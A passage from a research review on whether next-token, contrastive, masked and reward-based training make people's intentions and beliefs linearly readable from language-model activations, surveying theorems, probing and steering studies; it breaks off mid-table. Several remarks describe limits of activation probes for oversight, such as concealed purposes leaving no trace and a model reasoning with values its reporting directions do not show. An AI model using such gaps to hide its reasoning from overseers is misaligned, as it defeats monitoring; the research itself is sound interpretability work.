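Going from combinations of concepts to a single intention requires another assumption. The probability that the customer wants a refund is a sum over every possible combination of the other concepts, such as topic and tone, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the separate logarithms. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the context alone makes the concepts almost certain. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states the result directly for individual concepts, but it also requires the uncertainty remaining after reading the context to approach zero. For a probe for a single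 intention, these guarantees therefore cover intentions that an ideal reader would find obvious from the context.

### Tests on simulations and language models

In the simulations for *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a few underlying concepts generated a set of binary variables, and a small network learned to predict one hidden variable from the others. With three concepts, linear classifiers on the network's activations identified the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the theory predicts, because more observations leave less doubt about the concepts. Accuracy also held up with four to eight concepts and with several patterns of dependence among them.

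Nobody can list all the concepts behind real text, so Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on language models. They used 27 concepts, each with its own set of word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepts" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they calculated the difference between the activations for the two kinds of word and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Each classifier should align with the difference for its own concept and not with the others. They found approximately this pattern in models from the Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. It persisted when they calculated the differences from half of the pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half, with shuffled labels as a baseline.

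None of the 27 concepts is an intention, and most concern word forms or translation. Results were similar for eight additional contrasts tested on Pythia, including good versus bad and authentic versus fake. But this alignment is fairly weak evidence for the formula, because it would appear in any model that encoded each concept along a consistent direction, whether or not its activations contained log-probabilities.

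Liu and colleagues also tried to check the assumption about ε. They treated the outputs of the 27 classifiers as rough probabilities that sum to 1, and measured how far the largest fell short of 1. Even at the 5% quantile, the favourable end of the range, the shortfall was 0.75, while the theorem needs a value near zero. They estimated the error to be at most 0.086, but it is this small partly because |log ε| is small when ε is close to 1. They caution that the shortfall is only a proxy for ε. It may well be too pessimistic, because the concepts don't exclude one another and forcing their probabilities to sum to 1 pushes each one down.

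### Concepts that the next token reveals

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) explains linearity differently. It assumes that concepts are binary and that each token corresponds to exactly one combination of them, so the next token determines the value of every concept. The context may leave some concepts undetermined. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word concerns royalty but not whether it will be "king" or "queen".

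Their first result concerns pairs of tokens that differ in one concept. Suppose that in every context that leaves the ruler's sex open, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" and of "man" against "woman" both equal the overall log-odds of male against female. The softmax equation then implies that g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with the activations for every such context. So the two differences must be parallel, apart from any components orthogonal to all of those activations.

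The assumption about log-odds holds if all concepts are independent. Independence is unrealistic for intentions, because a letter about a broken kettle is more likely to request a refund than one about a birthday card.

Jiang and colleagues therefore turn to the training algorithm. When the context establishes that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax with finite vectors can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps lengthening the vectors to lower the loss. Many directions would work, but with losses of this type, gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that reduce the loss, is known to tend toward the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. This direction depends only on the contexts, so it is the same for every pair of tokens that differs in the ruler's sex. A tendency toward one of many equally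 good solutions is called an implicit bias.

The proof covers a simplified part of next-token training in which the context vectors stay fixed. If the context vectors are trained too, and start out orthogonal and equal in length, the differences between them also align with the differences between token vectors. This second result matters more for probes because they read the contexts' activations, not the token vectors.

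In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between the relevant differences was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In Llama-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with related token concepts than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations.

Both arguments fit grammatical number or the language of a text better than intentions. No word that follows "Is the bank open on Sunday?" reveals why the stranger wants to know. The implicit bias also depends on some words being impossible, and goals seldom make a word impossible. A customer who wants a replacement may still write "refund", as in "I don't want a refund".

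### What contrastive training keeps

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove a stronger result for training with InfoNCE. They assume that each observation comes from a hidden point z on a sphere, that these points are spread evenly over it, and that different points always produce different observations. They also assume that the hidden point z̃ of a matching item has a probability density proportional to exp(κzᵀz̃), so it tends to lie near z, and nearer when κ is larger. If the model reaches the lowest possible loss with unlimited mismatched examples, its representation equals the hidden point up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

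The proof first shows that as the number of mismatches grows, the loss approaches a measure of how badly the model predicts the matching item's hidden point. Second, a model that minimises this measure must preserve the product zᵀz̃ for every pair of points, up to a constant factor. Third, the only maps of a sphere that preserve it this way are rotations and reflections, combined with a change of scale. Zimmermann and colleagues also extend the result to other shapes, such as boxes, and found in experiments that it held approximately even when they violated some of the assumptions.

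In this setup, matching items resemble each other in every component of z, so keeping every component helps the model tell matches from mismatches. If one component instead varied independently between matching items, it would be useless for this task, and the model could discard it without increasing the loss.

The choice of pairs therefore affects which intentions a probe can find. If a developer pairs messages from the same complaint, the customer may want a refund throughout, but ask a question in one message and thank the clerk in another. Training on these pairs rewards the model for keeping the overall goal, but the model may discard the purpose of each message. If the developer instead pairs each message with the clerk's immediate reply, that purpose becomes more useful, because the clerk responds differently to a question than to a thank-you.

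### Training with labels

Intentions usually come in distinct kinds and don't spread evenly over a sphere. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) instead assume that each class has a central point on the sphere, with the hidden points of its members clustered around it. As before, different hidden points must produce different observations. A classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the next-token loss with classes in place of tokens, then recovers the hidden points up to a linear map.

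A variable can become linearly readable even if it isn't the training label. A model trained to route messages to the right department might make their urgency linearly readable, if departments differ in how urgent their messages tend to be. However, the theorem requires enough classes, spread widely enough, to cover every dimension of the hidden space. Covering d dimensions takes at least d + 1 classes, so the theorem doesn't apply to a spam filter with two labels if the hidden space has more than one dimension. Reizinger and colleagues found support for the theorem in simulated data and standard image datasets, but did not test it on intentions.

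### Does any of this apply to masked or reward-based training?

Masked language models also end in a softmax over tokens. Nielsen and colleagues place BERT in the same family of models as GPT-2, and the log-odds equation applies to both. The derivation in *I Predict Therefore I Am* also works if x is the visible text on both sides of a gap and y is the hidden token. In the simulations from that paper and from Jiang and colleagues, models predicted hidden variables from the remaining ones, which is closer to masked training than to left-to-right prediction.

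A masked model's activations contain a different inference because its input also includes anything the customer admits later. The result applies only to the activations at the masked position, not to an average over the whole passage, because the model feeds only those activations into the softmax.

There seems to be no comparable theorem for reward-based training. If a model chooses actions through a softmax, the log-odds of its actions are linearly readable from its final activations, but reward doesn't tie those log-odds to the probabilities of anyone's goals. As with the partner who opened doors for the walker, the best action may be the same however confident the model is about the goal, so the final activations can be the same too.

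The closest result is by Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025). In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, they give what they describe as the first such guarantee for reinforcement learning. They study agents that learn varied skills without reward from the environment. A contrastive loss trains the agent's representation to identify the current skill from two consecutive observations, and the agent rewards itself for behaviour that makes the skill easy to identify. If the skills are varied enough and some geometric assumptions hold, the representation recovers the state of the environment up to a linear map. In simulated robots, linear maps recovered much of the true state. But the guarantee comes from the contrastive loss and covers states such as a robot's position, not the goals of other agents.

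Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something about success at tasks, regardless of how an agent was trained. Consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By asking it to choose between carefully designed goals, an experimenter can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

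$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.07. There is no such guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The experimenter recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices, though, so they might not be linearly readable from its activations. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the full state of the environment, so it doesn't cover people with private goals.

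### Intentions that leave no trace

The contrastive and classification theorems require different hidden variables to produce different observations. Concealment violates this requirement, because a burglar and an honest customer can use the same words to ask whether a shop opens on Sundays. Liu and colleagues deliberately avoid the requirement, citing a speaker's intent as something that can shape a sentence without being observable in it. They instead assume that ε is close to zero. But if two purposes remain equally plausible after the next token, ε is at least 0.5 and their approximation is no longer justified.

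The theorem may apply and still be useless for detecting a concealed purpose that is rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask about Sunday opening is a burglar, and that burglars ask exactly as everyone else does. The reader is 99.9% certain that each asker is honest, so ε can be tiny. But identical text produces identical activations, so no probe can pick out the burglars. The theorem recovers the intention that the text supports, which may not be the speaker's actual intention.

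Burglars might reveal their intention over a longer conversation. If the remarks were independent and burglars were twice as likely as customers to make each one, ten remarks would raise the probability that the speaker is a burglar from one in 1,000 to about one half. But even then, the evidence has to affect the next token to reach the last layer. A clerk who suspects nothing says "No, only on weekdays" to everyone, so a model can predict that reply without encoding the speaker's intention in its last layer.

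### Finding the direction

Even when an intention is linearly encoded, the theorems don't identify its direction. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, goal + mood and goal − mood. A probe can recover the goal by adding them, but no one could tell from the activations alone that the sum represents the goal. The predictions don't determine the direction either, because multiplying every activation vector by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the token vectors to compensate, would leave them unchanged.

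*Concept Component Analysis* tries to separate the concepts without labels by assuming that only a few are active in any context. The paper describes the problem as ill-posed without such an assumption, because many different separations fit the same activations. The alternative is to train a probe on labelled examples, but the probe may learn something that merely coincides with the goal in those examples, such as the customer's mood.

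The results for language models also concern only the last layer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies often found linear encodings in the middle layers, and that some of these had faded or changed by the output. Their theorem doesn't explain those encodings.

Finally, the proofs assume a model that has minimised its loss perfectly. In that ideal case, linear structure depends more on the data than on the particular network. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, if next-token predictors give exactly the same probabilities, a linear property holds in all of them or in none.

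But Nielsen and colleagues show that the models' predictions must match exactly for this result to be guaranteed. They construct pairs of models whose predictions become arbitrarily close even though no linear map relates their activations. They also found clearly different representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that the problem may be less severe in large models. Still, a low loss alone doesn't guarantee that a probe will find what the theorems predict.

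## What do language models encode about the minds of people in text?

Most experiments on what language models encode about people concern false beliefs, and there is less evidence about goals. If a character thinks a jug holds oat milk when it holds almond milk, researchers can test whether a model keeps the character's belief separate from the facts. They can use linear probes to read such beliefs from some parts of some models, and they can change what a model says a character believes by editing its activations. But studies of the mechanisms suggest that models produce these answers by combining general-purpose parts, some of which also process photographs and computer code.

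Many of these experiments used tuned models, which developers train on example replies, and often on human preferences, after next-token training. Only base models, which haven't had this further training, show the effect of next-token training by itself.

### Reading a belief from a story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, using short stories from a dataset called BigToM. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the jug, and labeled the statement by whether it was true and whether Noor would believe it.

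| Noor | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the swap | The jug contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the swap | The jug contains oat milk | No | No |
| Misses the swap | The jug contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Misses the swap | The jug contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained separate linear probes for the two labels on the final-token activations of each of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. Many heads outside the earliest layers revealed whether the statement was true. Most heads revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but the belief probes on a group of middle-layer heads were over 80% accurate on validation data. Mistral has 1,024 heads, so a few might score well by chance, but those heads wouldn't be concentrated in the middle layers.

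The second label is harder to read because it is an exclusive-or, like the speaker's intention in the dinner-table example. Noor believes the statement if it is true or if Noor missed the swap, but not if both hold. If a head encoded only those two facts, each along its own direction, a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right. A score above 80% therefore suggests that the best heads encode some information about the combination.

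Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict both labels at once by choosing among the four rows of the table. These probes worked on some heads too, but their success is weaker evidence that the model represents Noor's belief. If a head encodes two facts separately, their four combinations sit at the corners of a square, and a four-way linear probe can pick out each corner. The probe could succeed on a head that encoded whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap, but not what Noor believed.

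### Steering along the probe directions

To test whether the probe directions affect the model's answers, Zhu and colleagues added them to the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about the stories. The table gives Mistral's accuracy when asked what the character believes. The last column gives the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

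| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| The character believes the statement | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| The statement is not true | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| The character believes it, but it is not true | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered as if the character knew the truth. Steering with the direction from the belief probe had almost no effect, even though the probe could decode the character's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may have overpowered it. Steering with the direction from the four-way probe worked best.

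That direction may not encode a belief. Pushing the model towards "Noor missed the swap" would also improve answers about false beliefs and worsen answers about true ones. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, another tuned model, the same method raised accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74 and lowered it on true beliefs from 0.73 to 0.63. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose only from 0.37 to 0.38, so steering changed which answer the model favoured without making it much better at distinguishing the two situations.

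The best direction also helped with other kinds of questions. When Zhu and colleagues applied it, Mistral's accuracy on the false-belief versions rose from 0.30 to 0.40 for questions about what a character would do next, and from 0.22 to 0.38 for questions that required inferring a belief from an action. A direction that captured only the wording of one kind of question would probably not have helped with the others.

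*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with two tuned models that accept video, LLaVA-Next-Video-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. In the videos, two agents move between rooms on a small grid and can't see through closed doors. Linear probes on some attention heads, from the middle layers to the last, could distinguish correct from incorrect accounts of an agent's belief. However, an account could be incorrect because it used the wrong agent's view of events, so a probe might have detected the mismatched view rather than a belief.

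Steering raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 0.8% to 22.0% in LLaVA and from 23.6% to 31.2% in Qwen2-VL. Guessing independently on each version would get both right 25% of the time, so LLaVA with steering was still no better than chance by this measure.

### Model size, tuning and wording

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) compared belief probes across model sizes, kinds of training and prompts. Probes worked better on larger models and on fine-tuned ones. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more parameters to fit, but control tasks indicated that this did not explain the improvement. Changes to the prompt that should not have affected its meaning could make beliefs harder for probes to read. Editing activations could correct some of the models' wrong answers about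 beliefs.

This sensitivity is a problem for the claim that models represent beliefs explicitly, at least by Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, which requires a reading to stay the same when the wording changes. It is also a practical problem for an overseer, who can't control how people phrase things.

Zhu and colleagues' results are hard to attribute to next-token training because tuning improved them. The improvement doesn't show that another objective works better, because tuning changes both the objective and the data. The first stage of tuning is usually next-token training on example replies, which could help because the examples contain more questions and answers.

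Behavioural tests suggest that base models already have some of this ability. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 base and tuned models on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it while the first is either present or absent. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John looks for the book in the", and they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations. Fourteen models responded reliably to what the first character knew. The best accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, and the base and tuned versions of OLMo-2 13B were both among the top performers. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for model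 size and the amount of training data.

Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed OLMo-2 and Pythia models through training, which keeps the objective and architecture fixed while the amount of training grows. Only large enough models did better than chance on false-belief passages, and only fairly late in next-token training. The objective may therefore reward tracking beliefs long before a model learns to do it. Later tuning helped most with false beliefs that the passage implied through an action, such as looking in a box.

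Both studies also found that models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence used "thinks", a bias that people also show in Trott and colleagues' data. Rivière and Jones found that this happened in models even when the character had seen the object move. A probe trained on sentences with "thinks" might therefore partly detect the verb rather than the character's belief. The character who moved the object always knew where it was, but OLMo-2 13B's answers about that character also depended on what the other character knew. The model apparently did not keep the two characters' knowledge fully separate.

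### Looking up a belief when a question comes

A probe can show that information about a belief is present without showing how the model produced it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and two tuned Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

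Prakash and colleagues found that the model relies on ordering IDs, which are patterns of activation that mark whether something came first or second in the story. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the process has four steps:

1. At the words for the characters and containers, the model encodes ordering IDs that mark Bob and the bottle as first, and Carla and the cup as second (layers 20–34).
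2. It copies these IDs to the word for the matching drink, alongside the drink's own ordering ID (layers 33–38).
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the final token. Attention uses them to find the drink with matching IDs, and retrieves that drink's ordering ID, "second". The final token holds this ID in layers 34–52.
4. Attention then uses "second" to find and retrieve the word "coffee" (layers 52–56).

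Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In a lookback, the model stores the same reference in two places, and later uses one copy to find the other and fetch the information beside it.

The best evidence comes from copying activations between stories. Suppose a second story has Carla's cup first, and the cup contains tea. Copying the final token's activations from this story into the original one after layer 56 changes the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying them from any layer between 34 and 52 changes the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the activations at that stage represent "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. Prakash and colleagues found these effects consistently in 80 cases, all of them stories that the model answered correctly without intervention.

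When the story includes a sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses another lookback to bring information about those actions into its answers about Bob. Copying activations from a story with this sentence into one where Bob can't see Carla changed the model's answer about Bob's belief from "unknown" to the drink. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what information this lookback retrieves, but they think the information identifies Carla.

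These results support the claim that models track beliefs systematically, but the belief is explicit only briefly. Before the question, the model stores a set of links between characters, containers and drinks. A probe for "coffee" at the final token would probably fail at layer 45, even though the model has already computed much of what it needs for the right answer. The links also aren't obviously about beliefs, because when the characters can't see each other, the model could use the same links to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?"

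### Belief and reality in one slot

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides some of the best evidence about next-token training, because most of its experiments used base versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. A typical prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or what is true. The base models needed a few worked examples in the prompt to do both reliably.

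Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions along which copying activations from one prompt to another would change the answer. The directions they found at the colour words control the answer about Anna's belief, but they also control the answer about reality, with 87–95% of the effect they have on the belief question. The model therefore seems to store both colours in the same format, which they call a value slot, without marking either as a belief.

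The model separates belief from reality at the end of the question, where one set of directions selects the colour Anna believes the cup to be and another selects its real colour. To test this, Steele and colleagues copied activations along the first set from a prompt about a different object and colour. In every case, the answer changed to the colour Anna believed, not the colour in the other prompt. When they removed the corresponding directions from OLMo-2, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2.2% on questions about reality. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

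A linear probe alone would have been misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour words distinguished a believed colour from a real one with perfect accuracy in layers 1–28, but the slot that controlled the answer did not depend on that distinction. Steele and colleagues note that the two stages fit an earlier result by Bortoletto and colleagues, whose probes could decode reality in the earliest layers but a character's belief only at intermediate depth.

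Sometimes the text doesn't state a belief, and the model has to infer it from what a character saw. If Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but misses Ben painting it red, Carol should think it is blue. Changing whose work Carol saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. In base models, the directions that control stated beliefs also control most of the answers about inferred beliefs, and vice versa. The model therefore represents inferred beliefs in much the same form as stated ones, so probes trained on stated beliefs may also work on unstated ones. But the transfer from stated to inferred beliefs was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.47 on a scale where 1 is full control), and all of the prompts came from a few simple templates.

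Belief is only one of several contexts that models handle this way. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, with sentences such as "In the painting, the cup is green" and "Yesterday the cup was green". Directions trained to select the value in one kind of context also worked in the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect in the original kind of context, the average effect in the other contexts was between 0.71 and 0.89. The models did not treat belief differently from fiction, time or hypotheticals. Steele and colleagues found that reliable inference from what a character saw appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters. These three models are below that size, but the text here stated every colour directly, so the models did not need to make that inference.

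The smaller models also had separate directions for reporting a value and reasoning with it. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing the reporting directions always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Changing the reasoning directions always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clear in Falcon3, where changing the reporting directions also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. If beliefs work the same way, an overseer who reads the value behind a model's report could miss the value it reasons with.

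### Out-of-date beliefs, photographs and code

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked whether language models need dedicated mechanisms to handle false beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some tests on Gemma-2-27B-it, both of which are instruction-tuned. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the truck moves to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. Like Alice's belief, the photograph still places the truck on Elm Avenue, but it is not a mental state.

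They also used short Python programs. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, so `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. Like the old photograph, the copied list preserves the earlier state.

Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on another prompt, and measured how the answer shifted. Heads around layers 29–35 responded to whether a belief, photograph or variable had diverged from the current state of the world. Later heads, around layers 36–46, retrieved the answer. Across the earlier heads, the effects for beliefs correlated strongly with those for code (0.90) and photographs (0.76).

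The direction that signals divergence also transfers between tasks. Adding the direction derived from belief stories to 22 of these heads shifted answers about beliefs by 20.9 logits, the units of a model's scores before it turns them into probabilities. The direction derived from photographs shifted the same answers by 23.2 logits, and the one derived from code by 15.6. Transfer was weaker in some other cases. For example, the code direction had only 23% of the photograph direction's effect on questions about photographs.

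On this account, the model explicitly represents whether to use an old value or the current one. A probe that distinguishes false beliefs from true ones might be detecting this choice of value. The same might be true of the heads that Zhu and colleagues found, although they worked with other models. Testing such a probe on out-of-date photographs would help settle the question. If it responded to them as strongly as to Alice, its output would not be evidence that the model represents Alice's mind in particular.

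The findings don't rule out machinery specific to beliefs, because Sahin and colleagues only looked for heads that affect these answers in simple stories with two possible locations. Other parts of the model might matter in a story with several people who believe different things. Shared machinery can also be useful. An overseer who wants to know where Alice will look for the truck needs the model to combine "Alice", "old value" and "Elm Avenue" correctly, even if the model also uses the last two to represent things other than minds.

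### Desires and intentions

Neither Prakash and colleagues nor Sahin and colleagues tested what a model encodes about what people want. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) came closer in *On Emergent Social World Models*, although they did not train linear probes. They borrowed a method from neuroscience that compares brain activity during stories that require reasoning about minds with activity during stories that don't. In one story that requires it, a coach books an outdoor field for practice, and the model has to say whether the coach wanted to practise indoors or outdoors. A comparison story is about a printed bus schedule that has gone out of date.

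Tsvilodub and colleagues ran 20 models, both base and tuned, on four collections of such stories. Two collections focused on intentions, one on responsibility for harmful decisions and the other on what speakers mean to communicate. The other two covered mainly beliefs, with some desires and emotions. For each collection, they picked out the units (single entries in the activation vectors) that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the model's total. They then set these units to zero and tested the model on other tasks.

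Averaged over all models and collections, setting the selected units to zero reduced accuracy on tasks about mental states and on tasks about implied meaning. It reduced accuracy slightly more than setting the same number of unresponsive units to zero, but the difference was clear only for the two collections built mainly around beliefs. There was no clear difference for the two focused on intentions, even though the units for harmful decisions responded consistently to new stories of the same kind. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe the lack of a clear difference for the collection about communication as puzzling.

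Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about whether a goal is linearly readable, because the method finds units that are active when a story calls for reasoning about the coach's wishes, and those units need not indicate which wish the coach has. Removing some of them also damaged the models' ability to keep track of objects, which suggests, as in Sahin and colleagues' work, that some of the mechanisms involved are general. And because the main analysis pooled base and tuned models, it doesn't isolate the effect of next-token training.

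### User traits and chess skill

Linear probes have had more success with stable traits that people reveal through their behaviour. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) probed LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a tuned model, for its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. All four could be read from the model's activations during a conversation, and changing the activations along related directions changed the model's replies. These traits resemble the author types in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia because they influence a person's words throughout a conversation, whereas a goal may last for only one or two messages.

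*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) gives a cleaner test of next-token training, because Karvonen trained models from scratch on records of human chess games only to predict the next character. Linear probes could recover the positions of the pieces and estimate the players' skill. Estimating skill helps predict the next move because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. Adding a direction for high skill to the activations increased the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times, so the model's representation of skill causally affected its moves.

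Karvonen's result shows that next-token training alone can make a hidden property of a person linearly readable, in this case a player's skill, which is not stated in the game records. The result is weaker evidence about goals, because nearly everyone in the records was trying to win. A probe for goals would need games in which players wanted different things, such as a quick draw or a deliberate loss.

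## Do contrastive and masked training expose a speaker's intent better than next-token training?

In experiments from 2020 and 2021, the kind of request a speaker was making was easier to read from a frozen model after contrastive training on conversations than after next-token training. Masked training had no consistent advantage. However, the models were small, and most comparisons changed the data or the starting point along with the objective. More recent studies compare masked and next-token training much more carefully, but none was designed to measure intent.

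### Why matching replies should help

Suppose one bank customer writes "My card hasn't turned up yet" and another asks "How long until I get the new one?" The messages share almost no words, but a clerk would answer both similarly. Contrastive training can use the similarity between the replies because it trains the model to match messages with their replies.

Santra, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning for Conversational Data using Discourse Mutual Information Maximization*, trained a family of models called DMI in this way. The models turn a message c into a vector $e_c$ and a reply r into a vector $e_r$, and score the pair with a learned matrix W. InfoNCE uses the exponential of the score, so at the optimum

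$$e_c^\top W e_r=\log\frac{p(r\mid c)}{p(r)}+k(c)$$

where k(c) is the same for every reply. Now take two messages for which every reply is equally likely. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that $(e_1-e_2)^\top W e_r$ has the same value for all replies. If W is invertible and the differences between reply vectors span the whole space, this is possible only when $e_1=e_2$. An ideal contrastive model would therefore give both messages about the card the same vector, despite their different wording.

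The same argument suggests that concealed purposes will be hard to find in the model. If a thief asks about the new card in slightly unusual words but clerks answer as usual, the ideal model discards the wording that hints at the thief's purpose.

Santra and colleagues argue that predicting single words takes less understanding of a conversation than choosing the right reply. In their example, a reader could guess each of three hidden words from the surrounding sentence alone, but would need some grasp of the topic and of what the last speaker wanted to choose the right reply. Their argument somewhat understates what next-token training requires, because a model trained on whole conversations also has to predict the replies, one word at a time.

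### Twelve frozen models

*Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models* (Wu and Xiong, 2020) compared twelve frozen models on short requests to a virtual assistant. Each request is labeled with one of 150 intents, such as "freeze account", "lost luggage" or "tell joke", or as out of scope. The classifier was a linear probe, a single layer followed by a softmax.

They also measured how well the activations fall into groups without any labels. A standard algorithm, K-means, sorts the activation vectors into clusters so that each vector lies close to its cluster's average. Wu and Xiong then compared the clusters A with the true intents B:

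$$\text{ANMI}=\frac{MI-\mathbb{E}[MI]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(A)+H(B)\right)-\mathbb{E}[MI]}$$

MI is the mutual information between clusters and intents, 𝔼[MI] is the amount expected by chance, and H measures how varied each set of labels is. A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score 0 on average.

The clearest comparison is between two versions of TOD-BERT. Both started from BERT, have 119.5 million parameters, and were trained further on the same nine collections of dialogues in which people book hotels, trains and so on. One used only the masked loss, while the other added a contrastive loss for picking the true reply. The version with the added loss was among the best models by both measures. The masked-only version was not, and its clusters scored below 0.2 for intent. The intent dataset was not among the nine collections, so the benefit carried over to new requests.

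This result shows that adding a contrastive loss to a masked one helps. It doesn't show that masked training beats next-token training, and results from another of Wu and Xiong's models suggest the opposite. They trained GPT-2, a next-token model, on the same nine collections without changing its loss. In classification, this model was at the top with the contrastive version of TOD-BERT and a third model, ConveRT, ahead of the masked-only TOD-BERT. But it started from GPT-2 rather than BERT, so the two models differed in more than their objective.

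ConveRT was trained only to match Reddit comments with their replies, using 727 million pairs. With 128 clusters, it scored over 0.7 for intent, while nine of the other eleven models scored below 0.2. Its lead can't be due to size, because it has 29 million parameters, about a quarter as many as GPT-2.

### Why GPT-2 clusters badly but classifies moderately well

GPT-2 ranked in the middle of the twelve models when Wu and Xiong used the classifier, but close to the bottom when they used clustering. The two results are compatible because a linear classifier can ignore features that dominate the clusters.

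Suppose a model's activations for each message to a shop consist of two numbers. The first is 10 for long messages and −10 for short ones. The second is 1 for refund requests and −1 for replacement requests, and all four combinations are equally common. K-means with two clusters separates long messages from short ones, because each message is then at a squared distance of 1 from its cluster's average, compared with 100 if the clusters followed the requests. The resulting clusters contain no information about whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement, yet a linear probe that uses only the second number always identifies the request correctly.

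Wu and Xiong suggest an explanation of this kind, in which other factors determine GPT-2's clusters. They also suggest that the activations may not have the shape the clustering methods assume, or may contain noise that training with labels easily removes. Their examples seem to fit the first explanation best. One of GPT-2's clusters contains assistant replies that give a booking reference, a phone number, an address and a price. These replies serve different purposes, but all include numbers. ConveRT's clusters separate failed bookings from confirmed ones.

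Contrastive training has a more direct effect on how requests cluster because its loss compares whole messages with whole replies. The next-token loss has no term that pulls similar requests together. This difference matters mainly to overseers who don't know in advance which intentions to look for, since those with labelled examples can train a probe.

### Frozen and fine-tuned models on banking questions

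Santra and colleagues tested a wider range of objectives on Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank with 77 intent labels. For each model, they trained a classifier on the frozen activations, then repeated the test with fine-tuning, which also trains the model's own parameters. The table gives the accuracy of nine models in percent.

| Model | Objective | Training data | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
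|---|---|---|---|---|
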